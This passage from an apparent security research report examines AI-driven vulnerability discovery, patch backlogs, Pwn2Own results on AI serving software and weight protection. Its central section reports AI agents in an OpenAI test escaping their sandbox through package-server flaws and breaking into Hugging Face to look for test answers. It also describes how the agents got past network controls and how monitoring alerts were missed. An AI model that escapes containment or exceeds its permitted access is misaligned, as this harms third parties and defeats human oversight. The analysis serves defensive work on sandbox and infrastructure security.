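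Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a limited head start. Four months after Anthropic opened the model to its partners, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack on a browser component in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. The Zero Day Initiative's median time from report to fix is also about four months. Many flaws that partners reported in the first weeks would therefore have been fixed just as a comparable model became public, and users would still have had to install the fixes.

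### The cost of accepting a fix

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI has made finding flaws cheap but has not done the same for the rest of the work. They calculate the cost of a vulnerability report that a maintainer accepts as

cost per accepted report = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

G is the cost of generating possible findings, V is the cost of checking them, and R is the cost of preparing a fix and its tests. T is the cost to the report's recipients of reviewing, prioritizing and releasing the fix. N is the number of possible findings, and s is the share that prove to be real vulnerabilities.

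OpenAI's figure of $1,280 per kernel flaw includes the first three costs and the price of demonstrating an attack, but not the maintainers' time. If each fix took a maintainer four hours (an invented figure), fixing the 948 flaws would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years for one person. OpenAI's search and analysis took ten days. More computing power can shorten the search further, but the maintainers cannot expand their team nearly as fast.

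Human researchers also reviewed the findings before reporting them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). At the end of the ten days, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, according to Radar Digital. Another 43 had fixes in preparation, and developers were discussing 299 in public. Kernel developers who had found the same problems themselves did some of this work.

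The 299 flaws are a particular concern for anyone running a sandbox, because an agent with internet access could read about them before an official fix exists. Ten days is a very short time to judge the response, though, and many of these flaws may have fixes by now.

OpenAI started *Patch the Planet* (2026) in June with the security firm Trail of Bits to reduce the maintainers' share of the work. Engineers in the program review findings before passing them on and help write the fixes. Maintainers have still fixed only 24% of the program's reports, about the same share as for Anthropic's reviewed reports. Review and a proposed fix seem to help, but someone still has to decide whether the change is safe for everyone who uses the software.

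Companies that search their own code don't have to wait for outsiders to make this decision. They can assign staff to the backlog and release fixes when they are ready. Lbath and colleagues report that Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft all shipped many times more fixes than before. But fix counts don't measure how many flaws remain, and a company that creates more flaws will have more to fix.

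An AI company can treat the kernel on its own machines in much the same way. Linux is open source, so the company can install a fix its model has written without waiting for the official version. But a hurried fix could break something or add a new flaw. AI-written fixes can be good enough for regular use. Engineers later withdrew only 0.53% of the fixes from an OpenAI system that finds and repairs flaws for partner companies. But Lbath and colleagues cite two programs, and in the one with the lower acceptance rate, maintainers merged only 69% of the submitted fixes. An AI company that skips the maintainers' review would need its own reviewers who know the kernel well.

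The kernel's maintainers have also increased their output. In August 2026, a late test version of the kernel contained more than 400 fixes from over 230 contributors, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. Versions at this stage normally contain few changes. AI tools found many of the problems, and people wrote the fixes. The maintainers' capacity is therefore not fixed, though nobody knows whether they can keep up this pace for years.

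### Forecasts of when the surge will end

Some experienced people expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code. Lbath and colleagues cite a chart that Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, posted in August, and a report on the 2026 summit of kernel maintainers. Torvalds has similarly called the flood of bugs found by AI "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, because each fix improves the code.

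Others doubt that fixing flaws one by one will ever be enough. Lbath and colleagues name two such skeptics, the security engineer Alex Gaynor and curl's Daniel Stenberg, whose measurements in April did not show flaws approaching zero. These skeptics think new code and stronger models can keep flaws appearing as fast as developers remove them. Safer programming languages could change this by preventing many flaws.

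The optimists assume that flaws are sparse enough for a sweep to find most of them. OpenAI's second kernel search found almost six times as many flaws as its first, which is evidence against flaws running out soon, though they could still run out within a few years. The October search may have found many of the kernel's remaining privilege escalation flaws, or only those that GPT-6 Cyber can recognize. A third search with a stronger model, after the maintainers have fixed the 948 flaws, would help show which.

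Lbath and colleagues sketch an optimistic scenario in which the number of CVE records peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months. They base it partly on what happened after earlier audits and the introduction of fuzzing. If that decline had begun in October 2026, the monthly count would still have taken about 21 months to four years to return to its 2025 average.

An end to the surge in reports would also not prove that the kernel was safe for confining an AI, because the finders could have moved on to other software. Stenberg's age test would be more informative, and it suits the kernel well because researchers can tell when most of its flaws were introduced.

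## The flaws in OpenAI's package server, May to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI sandbox through previously unknown flaws in a package server, a program that supplied them with software. This is the only publicly known case of agents escaping a leading AI company's sandbox through unknown flaws in supporting software. It also shows what happened after OpenAI found and blocked one of these flaws.

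### Why the package server was part of the boundary

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit vulnerabilities, with some of the usual safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 166 kernel flaws in OpenAI's July search, also took part.

Each agent worked in a container with no direct connection to the internet. But agents often need to install software packages, which normally come from public websites. OpenAI therefore ran Artifactory, a package server from the software company JFrog, inside its research network. Artifactory stores packages and can download missing ones from outside, so the agents could install them without contacting outside sites themselves.

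The package server was part of the sandbox's boundary because it accepted requests from the agents and could also reach the internet. A flaw in its rules about what to download, or for whom, could let an agent escape even if the container, the kernel and the network filter all worked correctly.

Artifactory is also a large product that handles more than twenty package formats, along with user accounts, permissions and copying between servers. JFrog built it for software teams, whose members are mostly employees with no wish to attack it, but the agents at OpenAI were taking a test in breaking into software.

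### Two days from a fix to the next escape

On May 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some unauthorized internet access at about the same time. On June 26, agents used another flaw to gain administrator control of the server. OpenAI discovered this on July 5, after heavy activity by the agents made the server unavailable. It rebuilt the server and blocked the part that contained the flaw.

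| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI reports the June flaw to JFrog |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 9 | Two agents separately gain full control of the virtual machine that hosts their sandbox |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
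| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| July 27 | JFrog publishes fixes for 13 flaws |

The agents reached an outside website less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and within about a day of the tests resuming. Blocking the June flaw had made little difference, as we would expect from Geer's argument about dense flaws. As a made-up example, suppose a server has 20 flaws that would let agents out, and the agents have a 10% chance of finding each one during a test. They would find at least one 88% of the time, and removing one flaw would lower that only to 86%. If the server had just two such flaws, removing one would lower the chance from 19% to 10%.

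OpenAI describes at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that agents used between June 26 and July 13. The flaws were in how Artifactory renews login tokens, downloads outside content, stores container images and handles Ruby packages. The agents found them while trying to get answers to their test, without being asked to audit Artifactory, so an audit by the same model beforehand would very likely have found some of them.

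The whole chain of events was expensive, however. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts it at 3 million GPU hours (GPUs are the processors that run AI models). At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $6 million, about five times the cost of OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel. The agents probably spent most of that time on their assigned tasks, so a dedicated audit of Artifactory should cost much less.

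The events of July 9 also suggest that an audit could have helped. OpenAI says the second agent gained control of the virtual machine independently of the first. If two copies of one model find a way to do this on the same day, that way is probably easy for the model to find. Their success doesn't show much about how many other ways there were, because a capture-recapture estimate needs agents that search differently.

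The second agent then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent instead got out through Artifactory, the package server, for which OpenAI had left an opening in those controls.

The agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their test. They ran commands in 41 worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one worker to having administrative control across several groups of machines. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Hugging Face reported tens of thousands of automated actions.

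*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an early analysis from the SANS Internet Storm Center, advised treating OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it, because a story about a model hacking its way out also advertises the model. Better evidence now exists. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI took responsibility, and JFrog has confirmed and fixed flaws in Artifactory. The sequence of events inside OpenAI's network still rests mainly on OpenAI's account, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings.

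### What a code audit could not have removed

Several causes of the incident were not mistakes in Artifactory's code. One was that OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory login, which the agents used as a starting point for the June takeover. The shared login also let agents in separate tests share information without exploiting any flaw. An audit of OpenAI's configuration could have revealed it, but an audit of Artifactory's source code would not have. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads when it rebuilt the server, but the agents still got out two days later.

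Other people's mistakes helped the agents once they were on the internet. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset. The tokens' owners had exposed them by accident, and OpenAI could not have prevented this by auditing its own systems. Hugging Face's software also had flaws. An AI company can search all of its own systems for flaws, but it can't search every system an escaped agent might reach.

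On July 19, agents made the container escape mentioned in the previous section, using a kernel flaw that was already public.

The network rules around a sandbox can also contain mistakes. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the security company Check Point found that the rules for the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code blocked ordinary web traffic but left another type of traffic open. OpenAI closed this gap on February 20, 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

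People also missed opportunities to stop the tests. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert that ended the tests came 22 days later. If OpenAI had stopped the tests in June and kept them stopped until it understood what had happened, the agents would probably not have broken into Hugging Face in July, regardless of the flaws in Artifactory.

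By July 5, responders knew that someone had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI resumed testing two days later. It says its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' contact with one another, and acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The test gave the agents a reason to try to escape. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Removing impossible tasks would probably have led to fewer escape attempts without fixing any flaw.

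### Forty-three flaws in a month

JFrog published 43 vulnerabilities in Artifactory between July 27 and August 28.

| Date published | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 27 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| August 12 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 1 | 25 |
| August 25 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| August 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

JFrog's list has 20 earlier entries going back to December 2021, a little over four a year. At that rate, it published about ten years' worth of flaws in a month.

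Most of the 43 flaws do not seem to be new. For at least 34, the list of affected versions covers every version before the fix. Only three are confined to the newest branch, 7.161. Such lists can be unreliable, as Ozment and Schechter found with OpenBSD, and JFrog may sometimes have listed all earlier versions without checking each one. But if the other 40 flaws existed before that branch, people would have needed more than nine years to find them at the old rate.

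The 43 flaws were probably not all discovered that summer. Eight of the 38 published on July 27 and August 12 do not affect the newest branch, which suggests that JFrog had already fixed some of them there. The advisories do not credit anyone with finding these flaws, so it is unclear how many came from OpenAI's agents, JFrog or other researchers. In *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), the Dutch cybersecurity agency NCSC links all 13 of the July flaws to the OpenAI incident, but OpenAI's later report describes only a few.

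The most serious flaw was the last to be published. Under Artifactory's default settings, it could let someone without an account become an administrator. Its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329*, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The affected versions go back to a branch released in April 2025, so the flaw already existed when OpenAI's agents attacked Artifactory in July 2026. OpenAI does not report that the agents used it.

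JFrog may have already known about this flaw and needed longer to fix it. If not, the people searching Artifactory that summer together found 42 other flaws before they found its worst known one. A company that audited the product in early August could have found and fixed dozens of flaws and still been open to a complete takeover.

None of the 43 flaws is a memory error. Fourteen are missing permission checks, where Artifactory lets a user do something without checking whether that user is allowed to. These can be hard to confirm automatically. Mozilla's system could test a suspected memory error by making the browser fail, but a missing permission check may cause no visible failure. The auditor has to know who should be allowed to do what, and the code alone may not make this clear.

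Many of the flaws were in features that a sandbox may not need. JFrog's August 12 and August 25 release notes for the newest branch of Artifactory list 25 flaws, 15 of them in the part that handles packages. Several affect only one package format each, such as Puppet or NuGet. If agents install only Python packages, a much smaller server could supply them, and its operator would not have to find or fix flaws in the code for other formats.

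### Attacks on flaws that already had fixes

JFrog released fixes for the critical flaw on August 28 for all six branches it still supported. Outsiders began exploiting the flaw on August 31. One victim was OpenInfra Europe, part of a foundation that supports open-source cloud software. *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers got into OpenInfra's server that day. OpenInfra discovered the breach on September 15, when a legitimate user could not get access. It told anyone who had downloaded packages from the server since August 28 to stop using them.

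The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on September 2. Bissett (2026), in *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day*, notes that CISA gave federal agencies until September 5 to deal with it. An agency that updated on the last permitted day would have been exposed to attacks for five days. Bissett also notes that JFrog's advisory does not list unsupported branches as either affected or fixed. Operators cannot conclude from this that those versions are safe.

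Wiz's *Loud, Fast, and Everywhere*, an account of attacks on cloud systems, reports that outsiders exploited the critical flaw and two older ones in Artifactory. JFrog had published the older two on July 27 and August 12. CISA added both to its catalogue on September 11, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

A fourth entry in the catalogue may not reflect attacks by outsiders. Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) shows that on August 27 CISA listed a flaw in how Artifactory stores container images. OpenAI's agents had exploited that flaw in July, which may be why CISA listed it.

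JFrog concludes from the incident that the speed of fixing flaws is now the leading factor in security. It says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but that timing depends on which event counts as the first. Agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet by May 26. They exploited the flaw in container image storage from July 9, and it had no public fix until August 12.

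Fast patching mattered for the critical flaw, since operators had only three days to install the fix before attacks began. But even an immediate fix for the flaw OpenAI had reported could not have prevented the escape of July 8. OpenAI had already blocked that flaw, and the agents used another that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. JFrog fixed the July flaws three weeks after OpenAI's first report, faster than the Zero Day Initiative's median of about four months.

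### Whether Artifactory is running out of flaws

By late November, JFrog's public list had no entries after August 28, but JFrog was still fixing serious flaws, so the gap doesn't show that they had run out. JFrog's release notes, *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, say that an update on October 26 fixed several high-severity security issues. JFrog is withholding the details, including the CVE numbers, until it completes a disclosure review.

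JFrog also began requiring a login for its releases for customers who run Artifactory themselves. The public notes for some releases since mid-September do not describe the changes. This may protect customers who have not updated, but outsiders can no longer judge from the public record whether discoveries of new flaws are declining. An AI company that depends on Artifactory would have to get this information from JFrog or run its own repeated audits.

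Artifactory also depends on software written by others, so flaws could enter it even if JFrog stopped making mistakes in its own code. On November 2, JFrog updated outside components to fix four vulnerabilities, including ones in Java, Python and Go.

JFrog has kept adding features while fixing flaws. Its July 27 security release also added two services and support for three more kinds of package repository, two of them for AI agents' tools and instructions. Three of the flaws affected only the newest branch, which suggests that recent changes had already introduced some.

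Operators who wanted to avoid the new code could stay on an older branch and still get security fixes for most of the July flaws, which JFrog fixed in all six supported branches. But of the 25 flaws published on August 12, 21 affected all earlier versions and were fixed only in version 7.146 or later, so operators on older branches had to accept newer features to get those fixes.

JFrog has also made some features safer without first finding every flaw in them. Since September 5, Artifactory has blocked remote installation of plugins by default. OpenAI's agents had used plugins to keep control of the server in June and July. Customers who keep this default are less exposed to any undiscovered flaws in remote installation.

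The evidence from Artifactory is therefore more discouraging than that from curl. Searchers found dozens of flaws in a short time, one of the last they found was the most serious, and the vendor kept adding code. But the heavy searching had lasted only a few months, so this could still be the early part of a discovery boom.

OpenAI chose a quicker solution for its own sandboxes. On July 20, it began blocking access to Artifactory from the research containers, and it later removed the server from that environment. After that, any flaws left in Artifactory no longer affected this part of the boundary.

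### OpenAI's plan for its research systems

OpenAI's published plan assumes that agents may take over any single workload, service or machine, including through a flaw nobody has found. It requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist also considers containers too weak to hold agents.

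Two layers of network controls now restrict where this code can connect, one at the sandbox and the other protecting the larger group of machines around it. If agents had a 10% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers were independent, they would have a 1% chance of getting through both. But if agents can bypass both layers through a single service, the second adds little protection. Artifactory was a bypass of this kind in July, so OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

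OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test these systems regularly. The tests will cover software, supporting services and configuration, so they could also catch mistakes such as the shared login. OpenAI had already used its models to search critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities after the incident. It is also working toward continuous red-teaming, in which agents repeatedly try to break through its defenses and report what they find.

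Repeated testing is important because the boundary keeps changing. OpenAI notes that several small changes made over days or weeks can together create a security gap, so an audit done before a test may miss a gap that appears during it.

OpenAI will also have to choose carefully which models do the testing. The research model, which only a few employees used, was unusually persistent, and a less persistent model might have missed some of the flaws it found. OpenAI would learn more by having each new model attack a copy of the sandbox that isn't connected to anything valuable before giving that model a real test.

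Without waiting for these searches to eliminate flaws, OpenAI is adding alarms for attempts to cross the network boundary and tools to stop tests quickly. It has also restricted access to the weights of the research models involved. Another system examines models' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for.

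A new rule for responders may help more than earlier detection. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from this monitoring is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, OpenAI had traced an alert to the right test, but the test continued.

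## Inference servers and GPU container software at Pwn2Own

Artifactory only supplied packages to OpenAI's agents. The programs that run a model are closer to its weights, and many of them are only a few years old. Researchers have attacked several of these programs at Pwn2Own, a public hacking contest that added AI software to its targets in 2025. The results give some idea of how many flaws this software has and how often different researchers find the same ones.

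### From a request to the weights

A request to an AI model often reaches a gateway first. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, accepts requests in a common format and forwards them to whichever model the user chose. It usually holds the keys that give access to those models, though it doesn't load any weights.

The gateway passes the request to an inference server, such as NVIDIA's Triton, vLLM or Ollama, which keeps the weights in GPU memory.

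Companies often run the server in a container, which can't use the machine's GPUs by default. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is a set of libraries that gives the container access to them. To do so, part of the toolkit has to run on the host machine, outside the container, with administrator privileges.

An attacker who can run code inside the inference server can read the weights, because the server has to read them. Hardware protection for weights in use shields the server from the rest of the machine, but not from flaws in the server's own code.

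A flaw in the Container Toolkit can let code in one container take over the host and access any weights that other containers on that host are using. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) points out that an attacker would first need some access to a container. An AI agent running in a GPU container already has that access.

Leading AI companies probably write much of their own serving software, so it may not have the particular flaws found in these products. But it does the same job, and the companies still need some way to give containers access to GPUs.

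### How the contest works

The security company Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative runs Pwn2Own, where contestants demonstrate attacks live against current, fully updated versions of products. According to Trend Micro, makers know in advance which products are targets, but not which flaws the contestants will use. After the contest, makers have 90 days to publish fixes before the organizer releases the details.

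Pwn2Own's first AI category had six targets. According to *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* (Childs, 2025), contestants had to run their own code on the target, so tricking a model into giving a bad answer was not enough. For the Container Toolkit, the attack had to start inside a container and run code on the host.

An entry is a collision if the attack works but the product's maker or the organizer already knew about the flaw. In a partial collision, only some of the flaws were already known. An entry is a failure if the contestant could not get the attack working in the time allowed. The Zero Day Initiative's rules for its October 2026 contest in Ireland allow three tries of ten minutes each, so a failure is weak evidence of how secure the product is.

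The table combines the daily results that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative published in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026). It leaves out coding agents and one entry that the contestants withdrew.

| Year and target | Purpose | Success | Partial collision | Collision | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: Triton | Inference server | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
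| 2025: Container Toolkit | GPU access for containers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025: Chroma | Database for AI applications | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025: Redis | Database | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2025 total** | | **4** | **0** | **4** | **2** |
| 2026: Container Toolkit | GPU access for containers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026: LiteLLM | Gateway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026: Ollama | Inference server | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
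| 2026: LM Studio | Desktop program for running models | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026: Megatron Bridge | Converter for model files | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026: Chroma | Database for AI applications | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026: Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Database | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **2026 total** | | **9** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

Only working entries are counted here, because a failed entry can't show whether a flaw was already known. In 2025, 4 of the 8 working entries (50%) were collisions, meaning they used a known flaw. In 2026, 4 of 13 (31%) were collisions if the two partial collisions are included, and 2 of 13 (15%) if they are not.

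These samples are so small that the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84% in 2025 and from 9% to 61% in 2026. If collisions were equally likely in both years, a drop at least this large would still happen by chance about a third of the time.

The targets also changed. All four collisions in 2025 involved Triton, which nobody attempted in 2026. Chroma and the Container Toolkit were the only targets that contestants attempted in both years, and the five working entries against them included no collisions.

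### Known flaws without fixes

NVIDIA already knew about the flaws behind all four Triton collisions but had not fixed them, so the collisions are evidence of slow fixes. The second day's results include one of these collisions and the only full success against Triton.

The partial collision on Ollama probably had the same cause. Trend Micro says one of the two flaws was known but not patched. Childs instead describes the collision as an overlap with a previous attempt, but nobody had attempted Ollama earlier in the contest.

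A known flaw without a fix is as dangerous to someone running the software as a new one, so collisions count as successes here. By that count, 8 of 10 attacks worked on current versions in 2025 and 13 of 15 in 2026. These rates don't measure how hard the products are to attack, because contestants usually enter only when they think they have a working attack.

Trend Micro has also found that vendors are increasingly leaving reported flaws unfixed (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). The company has an interest in this finding because it sells protection for unpatched products. The finding does not necessarily conflict with the Zero Day Initiative's fairly steady median time to a fix, because that median leaves out unfixed flaws.

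### Whether the collisions show a thinning stock

NVIDIA may have known about no more than half of the flaws used against Triton, even though four of the five working entries used flaws it knew about. The fifth entry used four new flaws together. If each of the other four used one flaw, the five entries used between five and eight different flaws, depending on how many teams had found the same one, and NVIDIA would have known about 20% to 50% of them.

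In 2026, NVIDIA became a sponsor and offered its own products for testing, IT Brief New Zealand reports. Four teams attacked Megatron Bridge, and only the last had a collision. If each team had picked one flaw at random, the chance that at least two would pick the same one would be 50% with ten flaws to choose from and 12% with fifty. A single collision is weak evidence for the smaller number, but it doesn't rule out the larger one, especially if some flaws are much easier to find than others.

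Megatron Bridge seems to have had plenty of flaws. The teams told Trend Micro that they had found many ways to attack it, although they needed only one to win. The organizer had also excluded attacks through two features known to be risky with untrusted model files (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*).

All three successful attacks on the Container Toolkit needed one flaw to run code on the host, while the full successes against LiteLLM and Triton needed three and four, respectively. If a maker had fixed a random 75% of its flaws, an attack that depends on one flaw would have a 25% chance of still working, and an attack that depends on four would have a 0.4% chance. Attackers can sometimes replace a fixed flaw with another, so the real difference would be smaller. Still, auditing should protect a system with several barriers much better than one where a single mistake exposes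 the host.

An AI company can add such a barrier by running each GPU container in its own virtual machine. At Berlin in 2026, nobody attempted Microsoft's Hyper-V or Amazon's Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. The prizes were $250,000 for Hyper-V and $100,000 for Firecracker, compared with $50,000 for the Container Toolkit. The lack of attempts could mean that virtual machines are harder to break out of, but the organizer had also turned entries away. Contestants did break out of virtual machines run by VMware's ESXi in both years, and in 2026 they also ran code in another virtual machine on the same host.

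### Contestants with similar tools

Similar AI tools could also have led teams to the same flaws. Trend Micro asked contestants how they used AI in 2026. Every team whose disclosure its researcher attended had used a language model, most often to help write the required technical paper. Many used a coding agent to search for flaws, and everyone reported a high rate of false alarms at that stage. Some used AI mainly to develop the attack.

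Trend Micro says most teams used AI agents to develop their attacks and only a few worked entirely without them. Nobody reported using Anthropic's Mythos in the disclosures the researcher attended. Contestants with access to stronger models might have found flaws that these teams missed.

Collisions were more common among coding agents. Of the 11 entries against them in 2026, 10 worked and 5 were collisions. All four entries against Anthropic's Claude tools collided, including two on the last day. Trend Micro found that the flaws the teams found were similar, but it traces many of them to common developer tools that coding agents depend on. People without AI might have looked in the same places.

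I see little evidence that AI caused the overlap among the infrastructure entries. NVIDIA's unfixed flaws are a simpler explanation for the 2025 collisions, and the share of collisions was no higher in 2026, when AI use was the norm. The Trend Micro researcher thinks the software around a model may matter more than the model, and expects contestants to build their own search systems for 2027. Their searches could then overlap less, so collisions could become rarer even while flaws were running out.

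AI seems good at finding the kind of flaw that threatens an inference server. According to Google figures reported in *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026), 50% of the vulnerabilities that AI had probably found allowed attackers to run code remotely, compared with 26% of others. The difference may partly reflect what people ask AI to look for. The article also cites separate research in which attackers had used only 1% of the vulnerabilities found by AI.

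### Entries that never reached the stage

In 2026, Pwn2Own Berlin reached its maximum capacity for the first time, and the organizer closed registration early. Some of the researchers it turned away reported their flaws directly to the products' makers, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days*. Such a report could turn another team's entry into a collision if that team had found the same flaw. If the maker fixed the flaw before the contest, the team might have no working exploit to demonstrate.

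Trend Micro noticed more withdrawals than it expected but did not speculate about the reasons. If some teams withdrew because of last-minute fixes, the published number of collisions understates how often searchers found the same flaws.

Firefox's Pwn2Own results allow a rough comparison from before and after a large AI audit. Both Firefox entries succeeded in 2025. Childs listed three for May 2026, a month after Mozilla fixed a record number of bugs, but the contestants withdrew two and the third failed.

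We would expect this if Mozilla had fixed flaws the contestants were relying on. But three entries are very few, and the contestants may have withdrawn for other reasons. A researcher the contest had turned away demonstrated an attack that took over Firefox on Windows, so the audit had not removed every usable flaw.

Oracle's database also shows why a lack of successful attacks can be misleading. The only attempt on it in May failed, but FuzzingLabs, a team without a place in the contest, had another way to break in. In October, contestants in Ireland succeeded using five new flaws.

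Later contests will be difficult to compare with earlier ones because the organizer has changed who may enter. For Ireland, it limited entries to 80 and required most contestants to have earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). A change in the share of collisions could therefore come from a different group of contestants.

### New flaws in young software

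Developers released vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM in 2023, so bug hunters have had little time to find their flaws. If developers add flaws to a program at a steady rate, and bug hunters find the remaining flaws at a yearly rate of 0.25, about the average for the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, then about 70% of all the flaws ever added would still be undiscovered after three years, and about 18% after 22 years. A yearly rate of 2 from the beginning would reduce the share to about 17% after three years.

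Young programs also tend to change quickly. Trend Micro says Ollama is updated so often that a contestant may spend weeks preparing an attack and then find it no longer works. Some updates probably remove flaws nobody has noticed. Others may stop a particular attack without removing the underlying flaw, and any update can introduce new flaws.

LiteLLM continued to have serious flaws after the Berlin contest. Three teams broke into it in May, which gave its developers until about mid-August to publish fixes. On October 6, a contestant in Ireland broke into it again. The rules required contestants to get past the login, so this attack did not depend on having an account. A week later, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further vulnerabilities in LiteLLM that needed immediate patches.

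We can't calculate an introduction rate from these events, because the flaws found in October may already have been in the code in May. Researchers would have to trace each one to the version where it first appeared, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. LiteLLM's developers would need to check new code more carefully if most of the flaws were added after May, but if most were older, researchers had missed them in May.

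Prize money is another weak sign that flaws were not becoming scarce, since scarcer flaws should be more expensive. Pwn2Own Berlin paid $1,078,750 for 28 new flaws across all categories in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025), or about $38,500 each. In 2026 it paid $1,298,250 for 47, or about $27,600 each. But the organizer sets prizes in advance, and many AI targets carry smaller prizes than browsers or servers do, so the change in targets may explain the lower average.

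Trend Micro expects the attack surface to grow as AI products connect to more outside tools and services. Trusting input from these sources without checking it seems to be a common mistake in this software, and developers can repeat it with each new connection. But Trend Micro goes too far in saying that every AI product exploited at Berlin in 2026 had made this mistake. The daily results also list an integer overflow (a number too large for the space reserved for it) and a timing error in Chroma, as well as a memory error in the Container Toolkit.

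New products can introduce more vulnerabilities. In November 2026, the Zero Day Initiative published research by Nitesh Surana on container escapes through Docker Model Runner, a tool for running AI models on a user's own machine. An AI company can avoid some of these risks by keeping such tools off machines that don't need them. For example, it can convert model files on an isolated machine so that a flaw in Megatron Bridge does not expose the servers that answer requests.

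## Weight storage and the attacks that need no software flaw

Someone with a valid login or a job at an AI company may be able to copy model weights without exploiting a software flaw. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites one or possibly two leading models, from Meta and Mistral, whose weights had already leaked permanently. In both cases, the source appears to have been someone who had received the weights legitimately, so auditing the developer's code would not have prevented the leak.

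### How developers keep weights

Developers encrypt weights on disk, so a stolen drive is useless without the key. A separate key management system holds the key and releases it only to approved people and programs. Before a model can answer requests, its server has to obtain the key, decrypt the weights and load them into GPU memory. They ordinarily stay there unencrypted while the model runs. An intruder who controls the server, or an account that can request the key, can therefore get the weights without breaking the encryption.

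Many people and programs have some access to a model's weights. RAND lists five settings where a company has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, service to the public, and installation at another organization. Most of this work doesn't require anyone to read the full weights. Staff can use a program that runs or adjusts the model without giving them a copy.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that they cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

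### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report remains the standard analysis of how someone might steal weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. The report divides attackers into five groups by resources and skill, then describes the security needed to stop each one.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
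|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
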